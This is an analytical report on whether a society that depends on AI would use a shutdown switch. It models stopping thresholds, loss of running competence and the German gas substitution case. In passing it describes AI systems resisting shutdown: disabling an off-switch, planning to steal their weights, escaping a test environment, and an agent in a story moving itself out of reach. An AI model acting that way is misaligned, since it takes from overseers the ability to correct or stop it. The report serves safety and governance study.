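# Would anyone shut down an AI that society depends on?

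## What is the shutdown option, and what does having it require?

People who worry that an advanced AI system might do great harm are often told that somebody can simply turn it off. President Trump said something similar in 2026, that we "always have something to stop them". *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reported his remark along with the caution that no actual red button exists. Officials at the British foreign ministry asked Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI safety, whether we can just unplug an AI if it gets too dangerous. His essay *Un-unpluggability* grew out of his answer.

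The shutdown option is the practical ability of some person or body to stop an AI system from running. People want it mainly as a protection against misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues ends its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A freight-planning system that finds a shorter route nobody had thought of has done something unintended, but it is not misaligned, because its users welcome the result. If the same system kept its punctuality figures high by falsifying the delivery times its supervisors see, it would be misaligned, and they would want it corrected or removed. A misaligned system need not be conscious or malicious. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that staying in operation and gaining resources can help a system complete a task even when neither is its final goal. They add that this does not mean every capable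 AI must seek power or resist intervention.

Shutdown became a pressing issue in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that can act with little supervision) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and gained unauthorised access to a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Members of Congress responded with bills to make kill switches compulsory (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

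### What the reply takes for granted

Anyone who says "we can turn it off" assumes that the switch works, that somebody will use it, and that people can live with the result. This report is about whether somebody will use it. That depends heavily on whether people can live with the result, because a minister or executive deciding whether to stop a system will be thinking about the immediate consequences.

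Whether a shutdown switch works is mostly an engineering question, and for now engineers are not very worried about the simple cases. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it computing power (NDTV, *Can We Shut Down AI?*). According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward as long as they remain inside data centres. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, says in Zee News' *‘Before a swarm hacks the internet’* that a kill switch would probably work on many AIs for now, although it would mean "quite a lot of switches".

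Shutdown is harder once an AI has spread. If it had released a self-copying computer worm, Papernot observes, people would have to interrupt the copy on each device, all at the same time. A capable system might also try to disable its off-switch. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, uses the stock example of a machine whose goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee while it is off, so disabling the off-switch helps it reach its goal. According to Giella, however, Bill Gates said that AI systems do not yet take over computers and make themselves impossible to shut down, and that lawmakers would do better to require monitoring.

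That dispute matters here only where it affects the choice to shut down. Doubts about whether a shutdown would work can make people unwilling to try it. If a government believed that its switch would stop only some of the copies, it would expect to lose all the services but remove only part of the danger, so it would have less reason to act.

Even if the switch works perfectly, it is hard to say who would use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open questions when anyone should press an off switch and which new institutions might control an international one. It says that humanity loses if the switch is pressed too late, and that the most difficult hurdle to building it is getting key decision makers to agree. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find the American proposals dangerously unclear on who would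 use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Sourbut asks who the "we" is that intends to do the unplugging.

The people able to shut down an AI may also have their own reasons not to. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* says that the most powerful AIs run in corporate data centres and that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. It reports that when companies observed AIs planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they explained each incident away and took nothing offline. This is an advocate's account, and a company might fairly answer that a contrived test is a poor reason to withdraw a product. Procedures have also tightened since then. According to Scribner, OpenAI staff must pause an agent's activity after an alert unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. But pausing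 one suspicious agent causes little disruption, so a company's readiness to do it is rather weak evidence about whether anyone would stop a system that hospitals run on.

### Dependence

Dependence is the degree to which services people need would fail or worsen without the AI. Heavy use alone is not dependence. A bank might pass every payment through an AI but barely depend on it, because its staff could return to the older software within hours. Another bank might use AI only to check transactions for fraud, yet depend on it heavily because it could not lawfully release any payment without that check.

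The worry that dependence would undermine the off switch predates current AI systems. Conscious Entities' blog post *the kill switch* (2016) recalls a colleague who thought computers harmless because one could always pull out the plug, and asks what happens if the computer is running air traffic control. Someone would then have to land the planes with pencil and paper. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that growing dependence could make shutting AIs down "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible". "Impossible" seems too strong if it refers to electricity and hardware, but whether people could bring themselves to do it is the question at issue. Papernot expects computing power to become harder to use as a kill switch as institutions and businesses build AI into their work, because cutting it off would also stop their legitimate functions.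 He calls the drawbacks of such a move "enormous".

Sourbut gives two reasons this makes a system harder to unplug. First, unplugging it would damage other valuable things, which makes doing so less desirable from an impartial point of view. Second, particular people value each of those things and have an incentive to fight the shutdown, whether or not it is justified. A government could therefore conclude that a shutdown was right and still fail to carry it out, because people who would lose their livelihoods or medicines had organised against it. He expects some of the pressure to come from emotional attachment to AI systems, perhaps as much as from economic need.

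Legislators have also noticed that shutting down an AI could disrupt critical infrastructure. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a clause from a bill that would require developers to consider this risk when carrying out a full shutdown, but the clause does nothing to make a shutdown less disruptive.

### Two competences

Having the shutdown option requires stopping competence, which is the skills, access and authority needed to switch an AI off. Living with a shutdown requires running competence, which is the skills and equipment needed to keep essential services going without the AI. People easily confuse the two because with most machines, such as dishwashers, someone who can switch the machine off can usually do its work by hand.

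An organisation can keep its stopping competence, the ability to disconnect an AI system, after it has lost the ability to work without that system. Suppose a hospital adopts an AI system to schedule its operations, beds and nursing shifts. In the first year, three clerks who used to do this work check the results, and when the system fails for a day they go back to the wall chart. Over the following years two of them retire and the third moves to another department. New staff never learn which surgeon needs which anaesthetist, or how many recovery beds to hold free on a Monday, because the system handles it. The hospital throws out the wall chart. The head of IT can still disconnect the system in about a minute. She has the password, the contract allows it, the board has given her written authority, and the disconnection would work every year if she tested it. But nobody in the building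 can schedule tomorrow's operations by hand.

The ability to shut down an AI lasts longer than the ability to run a service without it, because shutting it down takes few people and little practice, while running the service takes many people who have done the work recently. The AI has taken over the work that kept them in practice, and saving that labour was usually the reason for buying it. The skill can therefore be lost without negligence, and the loss can go unnoticed because a successful test of the switch doesn't show whether people can still do the work.

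Customers can also buy the ability to stop an AI, and legislatures can require it. Scribner describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) that most AI laboratories already have ways to shut down their systems. The bill described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* mentions a provision for moving dependent services to a backup. But the ability to keep services running without the AI lies mainly with its users, since a developer cannot, for example, supply a hospital with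 clerks. Organisations must therefore have their own plan for dealing with a shutdown, as McEachran advises in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

Sienicki and Sienicki reach much the same division in a different way. They say the capacity to intervene depends on six factors: whether people can locate the dangerous process, observe what it is doing, find someone with effective authority to act, and isolate the relevant parts, how far important functions depend on the system, and how much independent fallback capacity exists. The first four belong to stopping competence. Fallback capacity is close to running competence, and dependence results when there is too little of it. They give no formula for combining the six, but an organisation that scores well on the first four may retain shutdown authority and still, in their words, "lack an acceptable way to continue essential services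 afterward".

They insist that the fallback be independent of the failure. A hospital that keeps a second copy of the same AI on another server is well protected against a burst pipe in the server room. But if the model is misaligned, the second copy is misaligned too, so it does not count as running competence. Conscious Entities had already suggested a better reserve, consisting of dumber but adequate substitutes and key tools that people can take away from the central AI and work by hand.

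### An option and a threat

People may want to be able to do something because they might need to do it, or because they gain when others expect them to do it. A fire extinguisher has no effect on a fire until somebody picks it up, so buying one is a waste of money if nobody in the house would ever use it. The right to strike can benefit a trade union without a strike, because an employer who expects one may raise wages.

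A shutdown option might be worth having for either of two reasons. Using it halts whatever harm the AI is doing, and the prospect of its use may change conduct beforehand. A developer who expects the authorities to stop an unsafe model, and the income from it, has a motive to test the model more thoroughly before release. An AI capable of planning might conceivably also act differently if it had grounds to expect a shutdown. An option can have one kind of value without the other. A switch that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, but using it might still save a country. A government that would lose more than it gained by shutting down an AI might still benefit from having the option, provided that others believed it would go ahead. Showing that a shutdown would do more harm than good therefore does not quite show that the option is worthless, but it does cast doubt on the threat, since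 others can work out the same thing.

### A country with four services

All the arithmetic uses one example, a country that runs payments, grid dispatch (deciding from minute to minute how much electricity each power station supplies), hospital logistics and freight on one family of AI models. Every harm is measured on a single scale, on which a catastrophe caused by the AI counts as 100. The shutdown cost, C, is the harm done by switching the AI off. For a full shutdown, which stops every instance of the models in all their uses, C was once 2 and is now 40. For stopping only the payments AI, C is 6. These numbers are invented to show the reasoning and are not estimates for any real country.

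The switch is the same whether C is 2 or 40. When C was 2, dispatchers still sat beside the AI in the grid control room, and banks could still clear payments on their old software. Since then, the country, like the hospital, has kept its stopping competence but lost most of its running competence, and this has happened in four services at once.

Losing all four services together may do far more harm than the sum of losing each one alone, because hospitals need electricity and deliveries, hauliers need to be paid, and power stations need fuel that arrives by freight. We therefore can't subtract 6 from 40 and put the harm of stopping the other three services at 34.

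A government that was certain of catastrophe would do less harm by shutting everything down, even with the harm of a full shutdown at 40. Real governments will have only an estimated probability of catastrophe, perhaps a small and disputed one. Their choice depends on whether it exceeds the stopping threshold, the probability above which switching off does less expected harm than carrying on.

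## Why might nobody use a switch that would bring society to a halt?

Whoever holds the switch must choose between a certain harm and a possible one. If the government of the example country shuts down its AI, hospitals and power stations are in trouble the same day, whereas if it waits, perhaps nothing happens. Writers noticed long before computers that dependence could produce this predicament, though few asked how strong a warning would have to be before stopping became the better choice.

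### Where the argument comes from

Samuel Butler, in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, called for the immediate destruction of every machine. He wrote that if anyone called this impossible, that would prove "the mischief is already done", because people had become slaves to their machines and accepted it. The letter is at least half a joke, and the inference is too quick. People would also refuse to destroy the sewers, yet they are not slaves to them. Butler also conflates being unable to destroy the machines with not wanting to. The modern argument depends only on people not wanting to.

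Butler returned to the idea in *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872, which includes an imaginary treatise called the "Book of the Machines". The treatise claims that people stripped of all their machines, and of the knowledge needed to make new ones, would be extinct in six weeks. It therefore rules out destroying every machine and proposes a partial shutdown, in which people destroy as many as they can do without, "lest they should tyrannize over us even more completely". The Erewhonians go further. They fight a civil war over machinery, which by tradition halved the population, and the winners wreck all the more complicated machines. Centuries later, everyone is thoroughly used to the change. A novel is not evidence about what a real country could survive, but even the six-week estimate assumes that people lose their knowledge as well as their machines.

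Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people, wrote the version of this argument closest to today's. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, quoted it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy thought Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. People let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without anyone handing over power or the machines seizing it. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running are too complex for any human to make intelligently, and people are so dependent on the machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

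Kaczynski's argument doesn't require machines that do as much as he assumes. A hospital can come to depend on a system that only does scheduling, once that system has replaced the staff who did it. He also gives no reason to think that society would lose everything by shutting the machines down, as "suicide" implies.

He also does not explain why people would not turn back earlier, when it was still easy. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) offers a general explanation, which people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, society has adapted to the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. In the example country, a full shutdown meant a loss of only 2 when the AI was new and nobody had evidence against it. If the evidence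 arrives now, acting on it means a loss of 40. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can still correct after they discover a mistake, and he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions, since people can discover a danger early and some technologies stay easy to abandon.

Society can also come to depend on AI without anyone having wanted it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes companies that must adopt AI or lose to rivals that do, and a society that relies on still more AI to cope with the complexity AI brings. It also makes the point, which Butler and Kaczynski missed, that once AIs are part of power grids or the internet, many people may object to an easy off switch because it makes the service less reliable. An operator could press it by mistake, or a saboteur could use it to cause harm. So a dependent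 society might remove its switch for sensible reasons long before anyone considered using it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them to work. As AI takes over that work, the need shrinks, so citizens who wanted the AI stopped might have little left to bargain with.

Oliver Sourbut lists dependence among six properties that make a system hard to unplug. The system may also gain power too fast for people to react, have power or harmful goals that people fail to notice, have backups, be able to defend itself, or spread. Those five mostly prevent a shutdown from working or coming in time, whereas dependence mostly prevents people from wanting one. Sourbut expected dependence to be the first of the six to have an effect. He compares a system that much else depends on to an organisation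 that is "too big to fail", and notes that developers competing for customers have an incentive to make their products indispensable.

### The argument in steps

None of these authors sets out every step. A complete version needs four premises:

1. Society depends on the AI so heavily that a full shutdown would do great harm.
2. Whoever holds the switch will use it only if they expect a shutdown to do less harm than carrying on.
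3. Before a catastrophe, they will not get evidence that is strong enough, and early enough, to make them expect that.
4. A switch that nobody will use when the time comes gives little protection.
5. Therefore, in a society that depends on its AI, the shutdown option gives little protection against misaligned AI.

The first three premises together imply that shutdown is a hollow option, meaning that it exists on paper but its holder would not use it when needed. Premise 4 then seems nearly trivial, except that a threat of shutdown might do some good by itself.

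The argument depends most on premise 3, which the older texts leave unstated. Kaczynski can go straight from dependence to his conclusion because he equates shutdown with suicide, and hardly any evidence would make suicide a sensible precaution. If a shutdown would be terrible but survivable, someone has to show that the evidence for it would be too weak or come too late. Sienicki and Sienicki more carefully claim only that dependence can put people under strong pressure to keep a system running, and that preparation can reduce this pressure. One can accept both claims and still reject premise 3.

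### The stopping threshold

How strong would the evidence have to be? Let p be the probability that the AI will cause a catastrophe if it keeps running, and L the loss from that catastrophe, which is 100 in the example. Suppose for now that a shutdown is sure to work. Then stopping costs C, whatever the AI would have gone on to do. Carrying on costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected harm is pL. Stopping does less expected harm when C < pL, or in other words when

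p > C/L

The stopping threshold rose from 2% to 40% as C rose from 2 to 40, even though the AI itself may be exactly as dangerous as before. Suppose a reliable adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. In the early days, a government should have stopped the AI on that advice, accepting a harm of 2 to avoid an expected harm of 10. Now it should carry on, because stopping would do a harm of 40. A government that ignores a 10% warning may therefore be making the best choice left to it, rather than acting out of cowardice or denial. Its bad choice may have come years earlier, when it let the dispatchers and bank clerks go.

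A higher threshold also requires stronger evidence. Suppose officials put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, and then a warning sign appears. By Bayes' rule, they should multiply the odds of catastrophe by how many times more likely the sign is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. For the probability to rise to 2%, the sign must be about twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming. For it to rise to 40%, the sign must be 66 times as likely. Some odd behaviour in a safety test could be enough to reach 2%, but reaching 40% would take behaviour that a harmless system would almost never show, and a company can usually think of a harmless explanation for what its product has done.

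Now suppose that the shutdown works only with probability s. If it fails, society has lost its services and may suffer the catastrophe as well. Whether the two losses add up depends on the catastrophe. One that wrecked the power supply anyway could not wreck it twice, so the total loss would be L and not L + C. On that assumption, stopping leads to a loss of L with probability p(1 − s) and to a loss of C otherwise. Stopping is better when

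p(1 − s)L + [1 − p(1 − s)]C < pL

which rearranges to

p > C/(sL + (1 − s)C)

With C at 40 and s at 0.5, the threshold is 40/(50 + 20), or about 57%. If the losses from the shutdown and the catastrophe add up, because the catastrophe further harms people already without power and medicine, the condition becomes p > C/(sL) and the threshold rises to 80%. Most real cases would probably fall between these two thresholds.

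| Shutdown cost | Shutdown sure to work | Works half the time, losses do not add up | Works half the time, losses add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 2 | 2% | 3.9% | 4% |
| C = 40 | 40% | 57% | 80% |

An unreliable switch matters little to a society that can live without its AI, because the threshold for shutting it down is still only 4%. For a society that depends on its AI, the same unreliability raises the threshold by at least 17 percentage points. If losses add up and the shutdown has at most a 40% chance of working, no evidence would justify it.

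Using the switch too late has a similar effect to using an unreliable one. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that once people and other systems have acted on an AI's harmful outputs, stopping the AI may prevent further damage but leave the earlier consequences in place.

### Why people might wait too long

So far we have assumed that the decider knows p, cares equally about all the harms, and chooses once. A real decider would have none of these advantages.

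One reason is that warnings are ambiguous. If one expert puts the risk at 10% and another puts it at 70%, the average is 40%, but a minister who would rather keep the AI running can cite the first expert in good conscience.

Steve Newman describes further pressures against a shutdown in Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, which was prompted by the OpenAI board firing Sam Altman as chief executive and soon having to take him back. A shutdown would immediately and visibly hurt particular people, such as shareholders, employees and customers. Its benefit would be spread over everyone on Earth, each of whom would avoid an unknown chance of an unknown disaster. Whoever controls the switch will also have spent years learning the reasons not to use it, while the reason to use it will be new and confusing. A shutdown that prevents a disaster also prevents the evidence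 that it was needed. Newman observes that if NASA had postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, there would have been no explosion to show that launching in the cold was dangerous.

He also thinks that small, reasonable delays would accumulate. NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached because moving it indoors would have set back the schedule. Managers kept persuading themselves that the forecast was acceptable, and by the time a hurricane was clearly forming, it was too late to move the rocket. In New Orleans, the mayor resisted ordering a mandatory evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived. In a short story attached to the essay, engineers ask to shut down an AI agent that has been secretly acquiring servers. Thousands of businesses rely on it, so the board gives the engineers 24 hours to investigate first. The agent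 notices that some of its servers are gone and starts moving itself out of reach. Waiting for better evidence can make the switch less likely to work, which further raises the threshold for using it.

Newman chose his historical cases because they went wrong, so they show that officials sometimes wait too long, but not how often. Launch directors postpone launches and mayors order evacuations fairly often, and few people write about those decisions. In his one real case of an AI shutdown, the company acted quickly. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, 16 hours after release, after users had taught it to write offensive messages. Nobody depended on Tay, so C was close to zero, and the threshold would lead one to expect a shutdown.

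Delay does the most damage when dependence is still growing. Suppose C rises by 10 every year, so that the threshold goes from 40% to 50% to 60% over three years. The evidence of danger also grows, and the best estimate of p rises from 35% to 45% to 55%. Each year the government correctly finds that p is below the threshold and carries on. By the third year it believes that a catastrophe is more likely than not, yet it still has no good reason to stop. Its mistake was to ask each year only whether to stop now. If it had also asked in the first year whether it would be able to justify stopping later, it might have stopped at 35%, or at least paid to keep some dispatchers in practice.

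The period over which people measure the risk also matters. An AI with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in any one year has about a 41% chance of causing one within five years, if the yearly risks are independent and nobody fixes anything. A government with a threshold of 40% would find the risk far below that threshold if it looked one year ahead, but just above it if it looked five years ahead.

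Some decision-makers gain from keeping the AI running. Suppose an executive fully counts the harm of a shutdown, which would ruin her company, but gives the catastrophe only half its weight because most of the victims would be strangers. For her, L is effectively 50, and her threshold is 40/50, or 80%. If she gave the catastrophe two fifths of its weight or less, nothing could persuade her to shut the AI down. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that a developer might keep using a model even after catching it trying to escape. That was a thought experiment, and how developers behave with a real model is better evidence.

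Newman expects that the person deciding whether to shut down an AI will often work for the organisation that built it, with money, career and friendships at risk. In Second Thoughts, he proposes giving that authority to an independent body, probably part of government, modelled on the range safety officer who destroys a rocket that has gone off course. He also wants regular rehearsals and unambiguous criteria written beforehand, though he admits the criteria will be difficult to write. This should help with divided loyalties and last-minute hesitation, but it does little about C. The comparison with rockets also makes the decision look easier than it would be, since the officer can see where the rocket is heading and destroys only one rocket.

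Society could instead let a machine decide. Sienicki and Sienicki note that automatic limits and precautionary shutdowns can respond to a warning signal before people understand what caused it. But a dependent society would find it hard to use a sensitive automatic trigger for a full shutdown, because it would lose 40 with every false alarm.

Two of Newman's other proposals would make a shutdown less disruptive. He would tell everyone that any advanced AI may be shut down and so should be kept out of critical systems, and he would prevent too much of the economy from relying on a single design. If people took that advice, premise 1 would be false. He still considers "we can always shut it down" an extremely questionable safety plan, even if all his measures were in place.

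### How much a rarely used option is worth

These pressures make it likely that people would stop the AI later than they should, but they do not mean that people would never stop it. As long as C is below L and the losses do not add together, enough evidence would justify any shutdown that has a chance of working. The option to shut down is completely useless only if such evidence always comes too late or the decider gives too little weight to L. Either could happen, but dependence alone does not guarantee it.

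An option that people would use only in extreme cases can still be worth something. Suppose there is a 5% chance that, in time to act, the government will get evidence that puts p at 0.8. Without a switch it would then face an expected harm of 80. With a switch that is sure to work, it can accept a harm of 40 instead. The switch saves 40 units in that situation, and since the situation has a 5% chance of arising, having the switch is worth

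0.05 × (80 − 40) = 2 units

A loss of two units is small compared with a catastrophe that counts as 100, but if 100 stands for millions of deaths, two units stands for at least tens of thousands.

The switch is worth less if other things go wrong. If it works half the time and the losses do not add together, the expected harm in that situation is 64, so the switch saves 16 and is worth only 0.8. If there is also only a one-in-four chance that the government would bring itself to act, the value falls to 0.2. A switch can therefore be more or less hollow, and people who call it useless may have the same small value in mind as people who say it makes us safe.

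Dependence also takes away value that this calculation misses. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a weaker warning that puts p at 0.2. When C was 2, the government would have stopped the AI on either warning. The option was worth 0.05 × (80 − 2) for the strong warning and 0.20 × (20 − 2) for the weak one, for a total of 7.5 units. Now that C is 40, the weak warning falls below the threshold, so the government rightly ignores it. Only the 2 units from the strong warning remain. The country has lost nearly three quarters of its original protection. Almost half of that original protection came from acting on the weak warning, which the government would no longer do.

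### If the collapse would be as bad as the catastrophe

The reasoning changes if shutting down the AI would itself kill people on the scale of the catastrophe. The harm from shutdown (C) would then be at least as great as the harm from the catastrophe (L). Since a full shutdown is worth choosing only if the probability of catastrophe exceeds C/L, which would be at least 1, even an honest and brave decider would never have reason to choose it. In this case, shutdown would literally be what Kaczynski calls "suicide", and his conclusion follows from dependence without any premise about evidence.

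Whether shutting down an AI could be worse than the catastrophe it would prevent depends partly on which catastrophe that is. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* warns that shutting down an AI integrated into power grids, communications and finance may be impossible without "civilizational-disrupting costs". But the paper is chiefly concerned with human extinction, and a civilisation can recover from disruption. By the paper's own standards, the harm from a shutdown (C) is therefore still smaller than the loss from the catastrophe (L).

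People who give weight to future generations will consider extinction much worse than a collapse, even one that killed billions, provided that the survivors could rebuild. Someone who rated the badness of the collapse at 100 and extinction at 1,000 would have a stopping threshold of 10%. Someone who counted only the people alive today might consider the two outcomes almost equally bad, and would have a threshold close to 100%. These two people could agree on every fact about the AI and still disagree about whether to switch it off.

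If the feared catastrophe were short of extinction, such as a war that would kill about as many people as the collapse, both of them would have to leave the AI running. Any long power failure or cyberattack could also destroy their country, which would be reason enough to reduce its dependence on the AI even if nobody suspected the AI of anything.

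## How much would it cost to switch off AI that a society depends on?

The figure of 40 for the harm of a full shutdown in the example country is invented, and the decision to stop the AI depends heavily on it. If the true harm were 9, the stopping threshold would be 9%, and a government told that the chance of catastrophe was 10% ought to stop the AI. People who think a dependent society would never use its switch usually assume that C is huge. Economists have some practice checking such claims, because industries often warn that they cannot do without something and are occasionally forced to do without it.

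### How much people depend on AI now

The share of companies that use AI is a poor measure of dependence, because a company can use AI heavily without depending on it. A better survey would ask each organisation which of its services would stop within an hour, a day or a month if its models vanished, and what its staff would do instead. The answers could differ greatly even between two hospitals with the same software.

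Public warnings about AI shutdowns are seldom this detailed. Nicolas Papernot says the costs would be "enormous" but gives no figure, and in NDTV he is mostly describing a future in which institutions have built AI into more of their work. McEachran quotes Gary Barlet of Illumio, who says losing a model could disrupt workflows overnight. McEachran also quotes Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, who expects smaller companies to be more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models. Both men work for companies that sell computer security, which could bias them but doesn't make them wrong.

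McEachran also reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks that found 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The survey measures whether they could stop an agent, not how much they depend on it. A real withdrawal, such as the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude models, is better evidence of dependence because the users find out what they can do without.

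### Why usefulness is a poor guide to the cost of losing something

Suppose the hospital's AI schedules 200 operations a week. If it stopped, managers would put nurses to work with a spreadsheet, keep the operating theatres for urgent cases and postpone the hip replacements. The harm would be the nurses' lost time, the extra weeks of pain, and the operations that came too late. Adding up the value of all 200 operations would overstate how much the hospital depends on the AI, because having a hip replacement in May instead of April harms a patient, but much less than never having it.

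The harm also depends on how long the AI is off. Suppose the example country's loss of 40 builds up evenly over a year, after which the country has a replacement. If its staff could restore enough by hand to halve the monthly loss after three months, the country would lose 10 in the first three months and 15 in the other nine. C would then be 25, and the stopping threshold would fall from 40% to 25%. Other losses get worse with time. For example, a hospital with four days of generator fuel is in much more trouble on the fifth day than on the first.

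A substitute that would work well alone can fail if it depends on another service that has also failed. A bank that has kept its old payment software can manage without its AI as long as it has power, but it can't run that software if grid dispatch fails on the same day and the power goes out.

### The German gas dispute

In early 2022 Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia, and it had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Germans argued over whether they could afford to stop buying. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, which relied heavily on Russian gas, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Chancellor Olaf Scholz warned that "entire branches of industry would have to shut down", according to Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023).

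Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues disagreed in *What if?*. They estimated in March 2022 that stopping Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by 0.5% to 3% in the short run. German GDP had fallen by 4.5% in 2020, during the pandemic.

Many people feared a cascade, in which a gas shortage would reduce the supply of glass, then bottles, then medicine, and finally worsen hospital care. To test this, the economists used a model with thirty industries in each of forty countries, based on records of what each industry buys from the others. Firms in the model can stop the cascade at any step, for instance by importing glass when German glassmakers cut production. The largest loss they found was 2.3% of national spending. They had written the paper in ten days, and they rounded the figure up to 3% to allow for what they had left out.

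Scholz replied on television that it was "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations forecast losses of 6% to 12%. Michael Hüther, who heads an industry-financed research institute, warned of two and a half or three million more unemployed. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn objected on more technical grounds that GDP does not reflect how much poorer consumers become when imported gas becomes more expensive. Bachmann and colleagues had also estimated the effect on total national spending, which does.

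The German government kept buying Russian gas. Russia then cut supplies from June 2022 and shut the main pipeline, Nord Stream 1, at the end of August, so the forecast was tested anyway. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) examined the results in *The Power of Substitution*. Two of the three had helped to write the original forecast, so they were partly evaluating their own work.

Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its usual consumption. Extra imports from Norway, the United States and elsewhere made up 33 percentage points of that. Germany also used about 20% less gas than usual, which left some to store. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. BASF made much less ammonia at its Ludwigshafen site, since making it takes a lot of gas, and got it from its foreign plants and other suppliers instead. Output in the most energy-intensive industries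 fell by nearly 20%, so Brudermüller had reason to worry about businesses like his, but the rest of industry produced only slightly less. GDP fell by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated.

These figures make a loss of 12% very hard to believe, since the economy would have had to grow by about 12% with Russian gas. They do not prove that the original forecast was right, because nobody knows how Germany would have done with that gas. Sceptics answer that Germany got through because it kept filling its gas stores for five months. Moll and colleagues calculate that if imports had stopped at the end of March, the stores would still have been about 25% full at the end of the winter, instead of 65%, assuming people had used the same amount of gas. They concede that their model left out an important effect, in which higher energy prices make consumers spend less and other people lose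 their jobs as a result.

The dispute mattered because the estimates affected what the government was willing to do. According to Moll and colleagues, it kept importing because it feared an economic catastrophe. A government that overestimates the harm of a shutdown by a factor of four will set its stopping threshold four times too high. Its option to shut down the AI could then be hollow because it misjudged C, even if it judges the danger from the AI correctly.

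People can easily make this mistake in good faith. A factory manager knows that his furnace can't switch from gas to another fuel by next week, and he concludes that the country can't do without gas. Moll and colleagues call this a fallacy, because an economy can adapt in ways that a single furnace can't. They say lobbying is another possible explanation. Anyone estimating the cost of an AI shutdown will have to ask the companies that sell AI and the customers who have built their businesses on it, who will be prone to the same mistake and have the same motive to lobby.

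### How far a little substitution goes

Moll and colleagues explain the German result with a simple formula. Let *a* be the share of spending that goes on some input, such as gas, and *g* the fraction of the usual supply that is left. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily producers replace the input with other things when it becomes dearer. If σ is 0, they follow a fixed recipe and cannot replace any of it. If everything else stays the same, output as a fraction of its normal level is

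[*a* × *g*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *a*)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Gas accounted for about 1% of German spending. If production needed gas in fixed proportion to everything else, losing 20% of the gas would mean losing 20% of all output, however little the gas cost, because a fifth of the workers and machines would have nothing to work with. If σ is 0.05, gas is still very hard to replace, but output falls by just 2.7%. If gas made up 2% of spending, the fall would be 4.5%.

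Moll and colleagues work out the losses for a 20% cut. The same formula gives the losses for deeper cuts to an input that makes up 1% of spending:

| Elasticity of substitution | Lose 20% of the input | Lose 50% | Lose 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 (fixed recipe) | 20% of output | 50% | 90% |
| σ = 0.05 | 2.7% | 36% | 87% |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.7% | 18% | 83% |
| σ = 1 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% |

A little substitution protects an economy very well against a small shortage but rather badly against a large one, because people first give up the units they can most easily spare. This makes the German case less reassuring about a full shutdown, which would take away all of the AI. When none of the input is left, the formula gives zero output for any σ up to 1.

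That cannot be literally true of a society that managed without the AI a few years earlier. Clerks, older software and perhaps other companies' models would do some of the work, which in the formula means keeping part of the input. Germany lost the Russian gas that had made up over half its supply, but its gas use fell by only 20%. The harm of a shutdown similarly depends on how much of the AI's work is still undone after people have found what replacements they can. A country with plenty of people and systems ready to take over might be near the left of the table, and a country with hardly any might be near the right.

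### Two infrastructure failures for scale

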